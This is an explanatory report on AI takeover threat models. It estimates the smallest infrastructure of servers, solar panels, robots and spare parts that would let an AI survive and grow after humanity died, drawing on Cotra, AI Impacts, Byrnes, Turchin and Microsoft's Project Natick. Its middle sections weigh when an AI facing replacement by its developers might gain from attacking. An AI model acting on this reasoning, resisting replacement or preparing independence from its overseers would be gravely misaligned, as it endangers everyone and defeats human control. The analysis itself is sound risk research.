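# How small an infrastructure could keep an AI running and growing without people

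## What an AI would need in order to run without people

An AI model is a large file of numbers and the software that computes with them. It does nothing until a computer runs it, and the computer needs electricity, cooling and a small but steady supply of new parts. People supply all of this today. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ask how much equipment an AI would need to do without those people, because the answer affects how safe people would be from an AI that turned against them. An AI that would stop running soon after its technicians died has a strong reason to keep them alive.

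Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defined a completely self-sufficient AI population in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She described it as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed it as a milestone that forecasters can use because the usual one, "artificial general intelligence", is so vague that people already dispute whether it has arrived.

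Under this definition, the AIs have to survive and multiply. With hardware like today's, survival would require swarms of robots to maintain and eventually replace the power plants, the chips and the buildings that house them. The AIs could begin to multiply through software alone, by shrinking themselves so that more copies fit on the same machines. Once they could shrink no further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. To grow on a very large scale, they would also have to deal with problems such as exhausted raw materials, pollution from their own industry, and geomagnetic storms. Cotra wanted a minimal threshold, so she does not require the AIs to train more capable successors, although she expects that they could.

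The definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might have all the skill needed to run power plants through robots while the plants' owners still employed human crews. If everyone then died, the AI would have to build and place those robots before the grid failed. Cotra thinks it might struggle, though it might also find some creative way out. She regards this dependence as a merit. She expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-factory equipment to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. An inventory of equipment is also worth making because robots, spare chips and power lines have to be physically in place, whereas a new skill can reach every computer in a network as fast as a file can.

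### What keeps a model running today

Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

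The smaller unit is the server, a single computer with several accelerators. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers. Each has eight accelerators (Nvidia B200 GPUs) with 192 gigabytes of fast memory apiece, two tebibytes of ordinary memory, links between its GPUs, and eight network ports to the other servers. Sixty of these servers trained a model with 102 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 204 gigabytes, so two GPUs in one server could hold the finished model. Training a model therefore takes much more equipment than running one.

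Training is also far more fragile, because all the accelerators must work in step and one broken part can stop the whole job. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that passes data between accelerators, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links last five years on average. With 100,000 links, the first failure comes after roughly 26 minutes. An AI that only needed to keep running could avoid most of this problem by placing separate copies on separate servers, so that a dead link would stop only one copy.

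Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers outside the building then release it to the air, in some designs by evaporating water in a tower. Epoch AI estimates that at peak load, for each watt the GPUs use, the rest of the server uses 0.53 watts, switches and management computers use about 0.21, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses take about 0.70. The whole facility therefore needs 2.44 times the power of its GPUs. These ratios come largely from Nvidia's reference designs, and real sites vary.

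A data center gets its electricity from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, and keeps diesel generators in reserve. Plans for one of Anthropic's data centers include 238 such generators. They are rarely needed for long. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that most operators had seen no more than two minor outages per site in two years, and that nearly all of these lasted only a few hours. Without people, an outage would not end, and supplies of gas and diesel would soon stop.

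An AI running without people would also have to recover from breakdowns. Lablup's cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 1.8 per server per year. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, a similar rate of about 1.4 a year for every eight GPUs. Many of these events can be fixed without anyone touching the hardware. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures produced error codes whose remedy is to restart a program, reset a GPU or reboot the server. Software can do all three, though imperfectly. A third of the 12 automatic retry sequences that Lablup studied ended with the job running again, compared with an eighth of manual attempts.

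Even where recovery is automated, repairing broken hardware often still depends on outside firms. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) reports cutting the time to return a faulty server to service from 56 hours to five within months, on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators. The five-hour figure assumes that a replacement is already on hand. In practice, repairs still depended on the schedule of the outside firm that serviced the accelerators.

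Estimates of how many people work at a data center range from about 50 to more than a thousand. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) quotes a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) puts the number at more than a thousand per site, counting technicians, facilities engineers, security guards and the staff who order and receive parts. Pitcock is an Oracle executive making the case for Oracle's projects to the towns around them, and his count includes sites that are still growing. Some of the gap between the estimates comes from differences in size, since JLARC's figure works out to one worker per 5,000 square feet and the new AI campuses can cover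 millions of square feet.

Even a thousand people is a tiny part of the total. Many more work elsewhere, running the gas wells, building the transformers, making the chips and supplying the businesses that do these things. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra also said that she would like someone to map the whole system and count the people in it.

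### Three grades of core

A core is the set of computers, power supply, robots, spare parts and factories that an AI would depend on if no people were left to work for it. Cores come in three grades. An enduring core runs until its parts wear out, a repairing core replaces failed parts from a stock of spares, and a growing core makes all its own parts and can expand. Only a growing core would meet Cotra's definition. The differences between the grades are easiest to see with a single server like those in Lablup's cluster.

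To serve as a lasting core, the server needs its own power source, cooling, and software that resets a GPU when it hangs. If it draws power in proportion to the 72-GPU rack, it uses about 11 kilowatts, and cooling and losses bring the total to more than 15. How long it then runs depends on chance. If IBM's monthly failure rates apply to whole servers, between about one in five and nearly one in two would fail in a year. A single GPU failure need not stop the AI, because a model that fits on two GPUs can move to another pair, but a fault in the main circuit board or the power feed would stop it immediately. Even without such faults, the GPUs would last only about five to seven years, according to an estimate by AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI.

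To become a repairing core, the server needs a stock of spare parts and a machine that can install them. The expected number of failures is the number of units times the monthly failure rate times the number of months. At IBM's rates, one server would have about 5 to 12 failures over 20 years. The spares must cover all of them, even though no one can know in advance which parts will fail. Lablup's cluster needs only three spare servers for 60 in use, but only because outside firms repair or replace what breaks.

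A repair robot adds more to the system than a stock of spare parts does, because the robot's own motors, joints and battery also fail. Lee gave the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow grinds down. The stock therefore has to include robot parts, and a second robot has to fit them to the first. Pumps, chillers and power converters need their own spares as well. The single server has become a small workshop, and it still stops for good once an essential part fails and no spare is left.

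A growing core would have to make everything on that shelf. This is a much larger step than the one before, because every machine that makes a part also has many parts of its own. Making a GPU requires a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, and that machine needs lenses, lasers and precision stages, each made in its own factory. Engineers who design self-copying factories measure progress by closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. They call the few parts it must get from outside "vitamin parts", and advanced chips are the obvious example.

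For this step, unwritten knowledge may be harder to replace than equipment. AI Impacts notes that each stage of the chip supply chain depends on a few key firms scattered across the world, and that much of their knowledge passes between engineers without being written down. Lee suggested to Cotra that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable AI could in any case relearn it from textbooks and by trial and error. The first answer requires automation to reach the chip factories while people still run them. The second requires time, and a repairing core with twenty years of spares would be one way to give an AI twenty years to learn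 to make chips.

### Why the size of a core matters

AI Impacts argues in a post that this dependence is reassuring. An AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would kill the people who run its power grid and make its GPUs, and so would probably doom itself. To be confident of surviving, it would first have to test that it could do all of that work on its own. People would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI might instead coerce or persuade the skilled workers, but there are many of them, spread across many countries. One reader commented that an AI seeking power would certainly need people for at least some time, and that the interesting question is how long. The reader also thought the post had missed obvious partial workarounds.

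That number of days depends heavily on how small a core can be. If a few servers, some solar panels and a handful of robots were enough, an AI could assemble a core quickly, perhaps from equipment that people had already bought for other reasons, with little for anyone to notice. The AI's need for human labor would then protect people only a little and not for long. If instead the smallest core were nearly a whole economy, with mines, refineries and chip plants on several continents, an AI would have to wait until machines ran almost all of industry. People would make that change themselves, openly and over years, and could slow or stop it. A repairing core falls between the two. It would not let an AI expand, but it would weaken the argument from suicide, because the AI would no longer need the entire supply chain on the first day.

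Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, studied how AI might cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he named four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. On that view, needing a large infrastructure to run without people would prevent an AI from causing extinction, even if it met the other three conditions.

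An AI's need for people does not rule out every danger. Cotra notes that AI systems could plausibly take control of the world, and keep it, while people still did essential physical jobs for them. The useful measure of that danger is how many people an AI needs. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argued in the debate, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubted that it could fall so far. He argued that even if machines do 99 percent of a job, the remaining 1 percent is spread over mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces everywhere, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. His objection is strong against an industrial core that copies the present economy, but weaker against one that uses fewer materials from fewer places, if such a core is possible. Needing people also would not restrain an AI that does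 not care whether it survives, or that wrongly believes it can survive without them. AI Impacts concedes that its argument offers no protection against an AI willing to destroy itself along with everyone else.

Nobody has built a core of any grade. Some real systems each come close to one piece of it, including a sealed data center that ran untouched for two years, robots that service computers, data centers on their own solar power, and small reactors that need few or no operators. The evidence on the pieces nobody has built consists of designs for self-copying factories and very small chip plants, an economic model of industry run by machines, and published scenarios of how AI systems could come to control such equipment.

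## The smallest proposal: one server, a solar panel and one robot

The smallest proposal in the debate over whether AI could outlast people is one server, one solar panel and one robot. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described it in comments on the online forum LessWrong and repeated it there in a post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). In his scenario, everyone on Earth is dead, and the server runs an AI about as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) and uses it to build a crude second robot from the parts of old cars. Those two robots build two more, the four build another four, and the number keeps doubling. A starting set of machines like this, from which a larger industry could grow, is called a seed.

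Byrnes thinks the story is plausible, and he told it because it is relevant to how long an AI would have a reason to spare people. He accepts that a single robot would not get much done, and in a later version he started with two, so that one could repair the other. With only one robot, a bad fall in the first week would end the attempt.

The plan has six steps, and each depends on something that could turn out to be false.

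1. The server runs on solar power. The panels have to work without the public grid, and they have to produce enough for the server.
2. The AI steers the robot in real time. There has to be enough computing power for this robot and for every later one.
3. The first robot builds a second. Its hands have to be good enough, the parts have to be within reach, and the copy has to work about as well as the original.
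4. The robots multiply. Each one has to build more than one successor, on average, before it wears out.
5. Salvaged chips and panels run more copies of the AI. The robots have to be able to reach the chips, power them and cool them.
6. The robots make new chips before the old ones fail. The AI has to learn a whole industry in that time.

A critic on the forum objected to the first step, arguing that power stations would fail within weeks of losing their operators and that the AI would stop with them. Byrnes answered that he had chosen solar panels for this reason. Many home systems switch off when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could rewire one with car batteries and the electronics already attached to the panels. The critic then agreed that an AI with its own solar supply could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly.

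The third and fourth steps are harder to defend. If each robot is a little clumsier than the one that made it, the robots get worse with every generation until one cannot build another. Students have built two-armed robots that cost tens of thousands of dollars and can cook a meal while a person steers them, so useful robot hands need not be expensive. But the students bought new, precise motors. No one seems to have demonstrated a robot building a working robot out of car parts, even with a person at the controls.

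### How much computing power the AI would need

Byrnes gives 75 percent odds that one gaming PC from early 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI of von Neumann's ability at human speed. He starts from the human brain, which he treats as an upper limit on the computation required. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If a computer needs one arithmetic operation to do the work of one signal, the total is

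10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 operation = 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second.

The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second. Byrnes considers the estimate of the computing needed to match the brain generous, because a program that used the brain's methods directly would not have to imitate each of its cells.

Byrnes's estimate depends heavily on his figure of one operation per signal, which is the bottom of a range of 1 to 100 in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At 100 operations, the same calculation gives up to 120 graphics cards. For memory, he first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, but he raised the ceiling to 100 in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorized at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, but he did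 not change his odds. Those odds also concern software that nobody has written, since he is asking what such an AI would need about three years after people widely know how to build one. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI held to a lower standard than von Neumann's would need 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 3,600 of the same cards.

At the other extreme, some people expect that steering robots in real time will always take something like 10,000 high-end GPUs per robot. Byrnes admits that he had not thought of this possibility when he first told the story, and that it would ruin the plan. The figure is a round number with no calculation behind it. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* roughly doubles that to account for overheads. The GPUs for each robot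 would therefore need about 14 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

Existing models give a firmer figure than either guess. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, is one of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can interpret images as well as text. Most of the parameters take up four bits each, so the whole model occupies about 1.4 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a program for running models, recommends a single server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, which the model barely fits into. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, but that many would suit a company with many customers rather than a lone AI.

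The eight-GPU server draws 14.5 kilowatts and weighs 168 kilograms, according to Nvidia. Cooling and electrical losses would bring the total to about 21 kilowatts at the ratios typical of large data centers. A household solar panel produces around 400 watts in full sun, so Byrnes's single panel could at best run his gaming PC on a sunny day. The server alone would need 37 panels at noon, and several times as many, plus batteries, to run through the night.

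Such a model could steer one to three robots if it sent each one ten commands a second, with ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per command. In vLLM's test for a single user on 16 GPUs of a closely related type, the model produced 118 tokens a second, enough for one robot. It produced 370 a second, enough for three, when a small helper model drafted tokens for the large one to check.

The AI would do better to leave balance and grasping to a small control program inside each robot and step in only for difficult decisions, as Byrnes also suggests. If each robot needed one 300-token decision every minute, the same 16 GPUs could direct between 23 and 74 robots. Processing the robots' camera images would lower these rough figures, while handling many requests at once, as commercial services do, would raise them.

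Even the wasteful arrangement takes only 16 GPUs per robot, so the pessimistic figure of 10,000 looks wrong for steering, at least with models of this kind. A model of this size still might not be able to run the whole project. Kimi K3 can write software and read diagrams, but nobody has shown that it could design a robot around the contents of a scrapyard, and rebuilding an industry might take a much larger model.

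### What salvage changes

In Byrnes's story, people's equipment remains after they are gone, including more than a billion vehicles, rooftop solar panels designed to last 25 to 30 years, factory robots, and every chip in every building. Salvage gives a core that can do repairs an enormous stock of spare parts, and lets it expand for a while without making any of its own. Nothing refills the stock, so the expansion has to lead to manufacturing before the useful parts run out or decay.

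Accelerators would be the hardest part of this stock to replace. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, counting a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. The total had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of those were sold in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, 2026 would add about 33 million more and bring the total to a little over 50 million.

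How much such a stock could run depends on who is right in the dispute about computing power. In July 2026 Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s across four servers. At that rate, 50 million H100s could run about 1.6 million copies of the model. At 10,000 GPUs per robot, the same stock could control only 5,000 robots, and every AI data center in the world would have to stay powered. Five thousand robots might keep a few sites running, but they could hardly rebuild the chip industry.

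Ordinary computers would add to the stock. A post titled *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes running the model on an older server with two AMD processors and keeping most of the model in ordinary memory. This could work because the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so the server has to read roughly 52 gigabytes per token. Such a server can read about 400 gigabytes a second at best, which would allow no more than eight tokens a second. That is too slow to steer a robot's hands, but an AI alone on Earth could use such machines for planning that has no deadline.

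Distance is one of several things that would keep a robot from using most of the accelerators. Five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and they keep much of it in very large data centers. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. A robot that started next to it would have far more chips than it could use. In most other places it would find few accelerators but plenty of gaming PCs, which Epoch AI's count of specialized AI chips leaves out. If Byrnes is right that one gaming PC is enough, the AI could find usable hardware on almost any street.

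Electricity would usually run short before chips did. The 32 H100s that ran Kimi K3 would draw about 45 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads, which is the midday output of more than a hundred panels. The robots would therefore spend much more time collecting, moving and wiring panels than collecting chips. A 168-kilogram server is too heavy for most robots to carry, so they would have to take it apart or bring power to it. Many newer accelerators sit in liquid-cooled racks and would also need a working coolant supply.

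The final limit is how long the chips last, and estimates differ widely. AI Impacts gives GPUs about five to seven years, while Epoch AI says only that they generally last several years and that the exact figure is controversial. Byrnes expects chips to last decades if an AI keeps them clean and well below their normal operating temperature. The AI could also run a few chips at a time and store the rest switched off, which would spare them the heat that causes much of the damage.

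### The gamble on untested skills

AI Impacts warns that an AI which killed everyone would be gambling on skills it had never tested, and that warning applies to the sixth step. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not remove the risk, because most people have such hands and still cannot do most jobs. An AI without long-term goals might ignore the danger to itself, but AI Impacts points out that it would have less reason to seek power or kill anyone.

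The best reply relies on salvage. On the first day the AI would need to keep its server powered and to build and repair robots. It could practice both beforehand in a single workshop, where the work would look like ordinary robotics research. It could put off making chips for years, perhaps decades, and could survive many failed attempts. Byrnes also expects the AI to use slower and simpler methods than today's chip factories, which companies designed for low cost rather than simplicity. So the AI would not need the entire supply chain to work at once, but it would still risk failing to learn the rest before its chips wore out, and it could not rehearse that in a workshop.

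Alexey Turchin, who also writes about AI risk on LessWrong, reverses the order of events. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that first takes control of one country through human puppets, then has robots build more robots there for about a year, and only then attacks the rest of the world. He names chip factories as the main difficulty. This plan avoids the gamble on untested skills, but it has the drawback that AI Impacts predicted. Turchin writes that the robot industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, that it could be hard to hide, and that other countries would attack it if they saw it in time.

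Whether the gamble is foolish also depends on what the AI expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it gives itself a 30 percent chance of rebuilding from salvage. If it could wait ten years while companies automated their own factories, attacking now would be a bad bet. If it expected its developers to replace it next month, or a rival AI to act first, attacking might be the better choice. AI Impacts' argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is secure and patient, and weak for one that expects to lose everything soon.

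The assumption about solar power is the least doubtful of the six, provided the seed has dozens of panels or more. The 2026 hardware figures also make it unlikely that steering a robot takes thousands of accelerators. The dispute is now mainly about whether an AI small enough to run on a few servers could be capable enough to rebuild an industry, and whether robots can build equally good robots from scrap. A laboratory could test the second question today by giving an AI-steered robot a scrapped car and a set of tools. If the robot it built could not build another, the seed would never grow, and the AI would last only as long as its first few machines.

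## Project Natick: a sealed data center left untouched for two years

A core's lifespan depends first on how often its computers break when nobody is there to fix them. Microsoft measured this in Project Natick, a research program on undersea data centers. It sealed 864 ordinary servers in a steel cylinder, sank the cylinder to the floor of the North Sea off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and ran the servers for two years without opening it.

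### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft had commercial reasons for the project. A data center near a coastal city responds to users faster, seawater cools it cheaply, and a factory can build it as a standard module. The company also hoped to run such modules "lights out", with nobody on site, for up to ten years. A smaller vessel had already spent 105 days off the US Pacific coast in 2015.

The Orkney vessel was 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters across, about the size of a shipping container. According to Microsoft, it held 12 racks and drew 240 kilowatts. Naval Group, a French submarine builder, made it and adapted a submarine's cooling system to pipe seawater through radiators on the backs of the racks. The builders bolted the vessel shut with dry nitrogen inside at normal air pressure. It went 36 meters underwater on June 1, 2018, and came up on July 9, 2020. When a server failed, the operators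 took it offline and left it in place.

For comparison, Microsoft ran 135 servers in a normal data center on land. Eight of them failed, compared with six of the servers in the sea, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. The failure rates were therefore 5.9 percent on land and 0.7 percent in the sea, which agrees with Microsoft's published finding that the sealed servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land.

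Microsoft reports 864 servers in the vessel, exactly 72 per rack, while Data Center Dynamics reports 855. The smaller number may cover only the servers that Microsoft included in the comparison. BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* also gives 855 but says that eight failed. Eight failures would make the failure rate at sea about one-sixth of the rate on land, so six failures would fit Microsoft's result better.

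The factor of eight is a loose estimate because it rests on only 14 failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 2.6 to 29. Luck alone is still a poor explanation for the difference, since two equally reliable groups would produce a split this lopsided only about once in 6,000 tries. If both groups ran for the full 25 months, the annual failure rate was about 0.33 percent in the sea and 2.8 percent on land.

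The vessel still depended on people outside it. Its power came by cable from the Orkney grid, which drew about 30 percent of its electricity from the Scottish mainland in 2022, and a second link carried its data. The vessel's connection to Microsoft's network was due to end in May 2020, but the pandemic delayed the retrieval past that date. New equipment would have taken two to three months to arrive, so network engineers rebuilt the connection in software, according to Microsoft. An AI could have done that job, but it would have needed robots to repair the cable or run the grid. Natick therefore tested the computers in an enduring core but not its power supply.

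### Why so few servers failed

Microsoft's team thinks the two main causes were the nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and the absence of people who might knock cables and components while replacing something nearby. Before the launch, the researchers also expected dry air and a cold, steady temperature to help.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each of these contributed, because the vessel changed all of them at once. Separating their effects would require more groups of servers, such as some in a sealed vessel full of ordinary air, some in a nitrogen-filled room on land, and some in a normal server room that nobody entered. The underwater and land servers may also have had different workloads, which affect how hot a server runs. After the retrieval, the team took air samples, since gases from the cables could have changed the atmosphere inside, and sent the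 failed servers to Microsoft's headquarters for study. Spencer Fowers, one of the researchers, said in Microsoft's account of the retrieval that they still had to work out exactly what produced the benefit. On its project site, Microsoft still describes the two causes as a belief.

The cause of the reliability gain would matter to an AI running without people. If most of the gain came from keeping technicians out, ordinary data centers would also become more reliable without staff, though repair robots could undo part of that gain if they bumped into things as often as people do. If it came from nitrogen, the AI would need airtight rooms and a way to refill them with the gas, which ordinary data centers lack. A steady, low temperature would be even harder to maintain on land, because it depends on chillers that can also break.

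### Sealed data centers since Natick

Microsoft designed a larger version but never announced that it had built one. The design put 12 cylinders on a steel frame 300 meters long, with a suggested capacity of five megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Building underwater*. In 2024 the company confirmed the project was no longer active. Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data centers, said the experiment had worked and the company would use the lessons elsewhere.

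Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* gives a plausible reason for ending the project. A sealed module is hard to service and upgrade, and AI companies replace their accelerators with faster ones every few years. This is a serious drawback for a business, but it would matter much less for an AI that had no supply of new chips.

An underwater data center off the Chinese island of Hainan began operating in December 2022, and a project official said that it had since had no server failures and needed no on-site maintenance, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025). This would be a better record than Natick's, but the failure rate can't be calculated without the number of servers. At Natick's rate, 500 servers would have about four failures in two and a half years, while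 50 would probably have none. Some of the equipment was also installed long after the site opened. A photograph in MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers* shows workers lowering Hainan's AI computing cluster into the sea in February 2025, four months before the official made the claim.

A second Chinese site, off Shanghai, entered full operation in May 2026 and takes its electricity directly from offshore wind turbines. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 24 megawatts. The first phase had 2.3 megawatts and a single undersea module, according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026). Yu's *Deep Sea, Hot Data* (2026) reports that the module weighs 1,950 tonnes and holds thousands of servers. Some of the servers contain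 GPUs, so the site could eventually show how accelerators fare in a sealed vessel, but it has not run long enough yet.

Seawater also reduces the amount of cooling equipment that can break. Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that cooling takes about a third of the electricity in a conventional data center and would take about a tenth in an undersea one of the same size. But repairs require ships, and MERICS notes that crews may have to lift a whole module to the surface. Subsea Cloud, an American company, plans to keep a maintenance vessel near any large cluster, and expects it to raise a pod, replace the servers and return the pod to the seabed in six to eight hours. For smaller faults, the company relies on spare hardware already inside the pod.

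Panthalassa, another American company, wants to do without the cable as well. Its floating machines would make electricity from waves, run AI models on board and send the answers by satellite. It raised $140 million in May 2026. If the machines work, each one would be close to an enduring core, with computers, power and cooling in one hull and no crew. Data Center Frontier points out that every part has a precedent but that nobody has shown the combination is reliable.

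### What changes with accelerators

Natick's servers used much less power than the ones that run today's large models. The vessel's 240-kilowatt supply came to less than 280 watts per server. The same supply could run only 16 of the eight-GPU servers that Kimi K3 needs, which would still be enough for 16 copies of the model.

How often accelerators fail depends on what counts as a failure. The widest definition includes anything that interrupts a job. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or 17.5 percent per GPU per year. Meta's log of its Llama 3 training run, published in 2024, gives nearly the same rate when all 419 unexpected interruptions are included. Meta attributed 220 of those interruptions to faulty GPUs or their fast memory, a rate of about 9 percent per GPU per year. Many of those GPUs may have worked again after a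 reset.

A stricter definition counts only GPUs that drop out of their server altogether. Lablup had two of these among 504 GPUs in 55 days, or about 2.6 percent a year, though two events are too few to give a reliable rate and a restart sometimes brings such a GPU back. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have about 0.2 failures a year. If IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month applies to whole servers, each server would have 0.24 to 0.6 failures a year. Even the lowest of these figures is about seven times the rate of Natick's servers on land and 60 times the rate of those in the sea.

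Memory is one of the weakest parts. Lablup cites a breakdown of faults in clusters run by ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, in which memory errors made up 38.9 percent of the faults and slow connections between a GPU and the rest of its server made up 6.6 percent. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites field studies in which memory failed substantially more often than its makers specified, so an AI that relied on data sheets would stock too little spare memory. The same paper describes errors that corrupt data without setting off any alarm. To find these errors, the AI would have to repeat some of its calculations on other machines.

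Network links and power supplies caused fewer interruptions for Meta, with 35 from switches and cables and three from power supplies. Servers usually carry more power supplies than they need, so the log probably omits some that failed without stopping the job. If each of Meta's 16,384 GPUs had one link that lasted five years on average, as an estimate for larger clusters assumes, about 480 links would have failed in the 54 days, far more than the 35 interruptions recorded. Either real links last much longer or the software kept the job running through most of the failures.

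Nitrogen and an empty room probably would not cut these rates by a factor of eight. They protect contacts, connectors and cables, but many accelerator faults start inside the chip package, in hot memory and circuits that neither air nor technicians can reach. A cold, steady supply of coolant might help more. The obvious test would be to run a few hundred GPUs in a sealed vessel and a few hundred identical ones on land for several years, but nobody has published one.

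### How many spares a core would need

The simplest calculation assumes that each working server has the same chance of failing every year, however old it is. Call the number of servers N, the annual failure rate f, and the time in years T. If nobody replaces anything, the number of failures shrinks along with the number of servers left to fail, and the fraction still running after T years is

exp(−fT).

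If something replaces each failed server at once, the stock needs about

N × f × T

spares. This is an average, and an AI that stored exactly that many would run short about half the time. Random failures vary by roughly the square root of the expected number, so a safe stock needs a margin on top.

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 servers at Natick's rate in the sea, at eight times that rate, and at the low end of IBM's range for AI clusters.

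| Failures per server per year | Years | Still running with no repair | Average spares to keep 1,000 running | Spares to be 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% (Natick) | 10 | 967 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.33% (Natick) | 20 | 936 | 67 | 86 |
| 2.7% (eight times Natick) | 10 | 766 | 267 | 305 |
| 2.7% (eight times Natick) | 20 | 587 | 533 | 590 |
| 24% (IBM, low end) | 10 | 91 | 2,400 | 2,510 |
| 24% (IBM, low end) | 20 | 8 | 4,800 | 4,960 |

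At Natick's failure rate, repairs are hardly worthwhile. An AI that needed 1,000 working servers after 20 years could start with 1,069 and let them fail, with no need for repair robots. At IBM's rate, the same approach would take more than 120,000 servers, while replacing each failed server would take fewer than 6,000 in total.

Builders could make it possible to replace failed servers without a person or robot by installing spares in advance, connecting them to power, cooling and the network, and leaving them switched off. When a running server failed, software would turn on the next spare. This wastes hardware, because a server with one dead GPU goes out of use with seven good ones. A robot that could change a single GPU would avoid most of that waste. If each failure in the last row involved only one GPU, the core would need 4,800 spare GPUs instead of 4,800 spare servers containing 38,400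 GPUs.

Switched-off spares would help a small core even more. Suppose that 16 servers each hold a full copy of the AI, that each failure puts a server out of use for good, and that the AI survives as long as one of them works. If all 16 run from the start, the average time until the last one dies is

(1/f) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) = 3.4/f.

At IBM's failure rates, the last of 16 servers would fail after 6 to 14 years on average. Even 1,000 servers would only about double that time. If the AI ran one server at a time with the others off, the average would be 16/f, or 27 to 67 years, where f is the yearly failure rate per server. The longer figures generously assume that the shared power and cooling never fail and that a server does not age while it is off.

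The formulas also ignore that failures tend to share causes. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator for deciding how many spares a cluster needs, cites studies in which systematic failures, those with a lasting cause, were orders of magnitude more common than random ones. If only a few servers are defective, the AI can retire them and the rest will fail less often, but a design flaw will be present in every spare of the same model. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which followed 1,168 GPUs on the Delta supercomputer for two and a half years, traced how errors spread through a GPU's hardware, its memory and its links to other GPUs, so one fault can take more than one unit out of service. A careful planner would store several models of server and keep some copies of the AI on machines that share no links or power with the others.

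### Wear-out and the shelf life of spare parts

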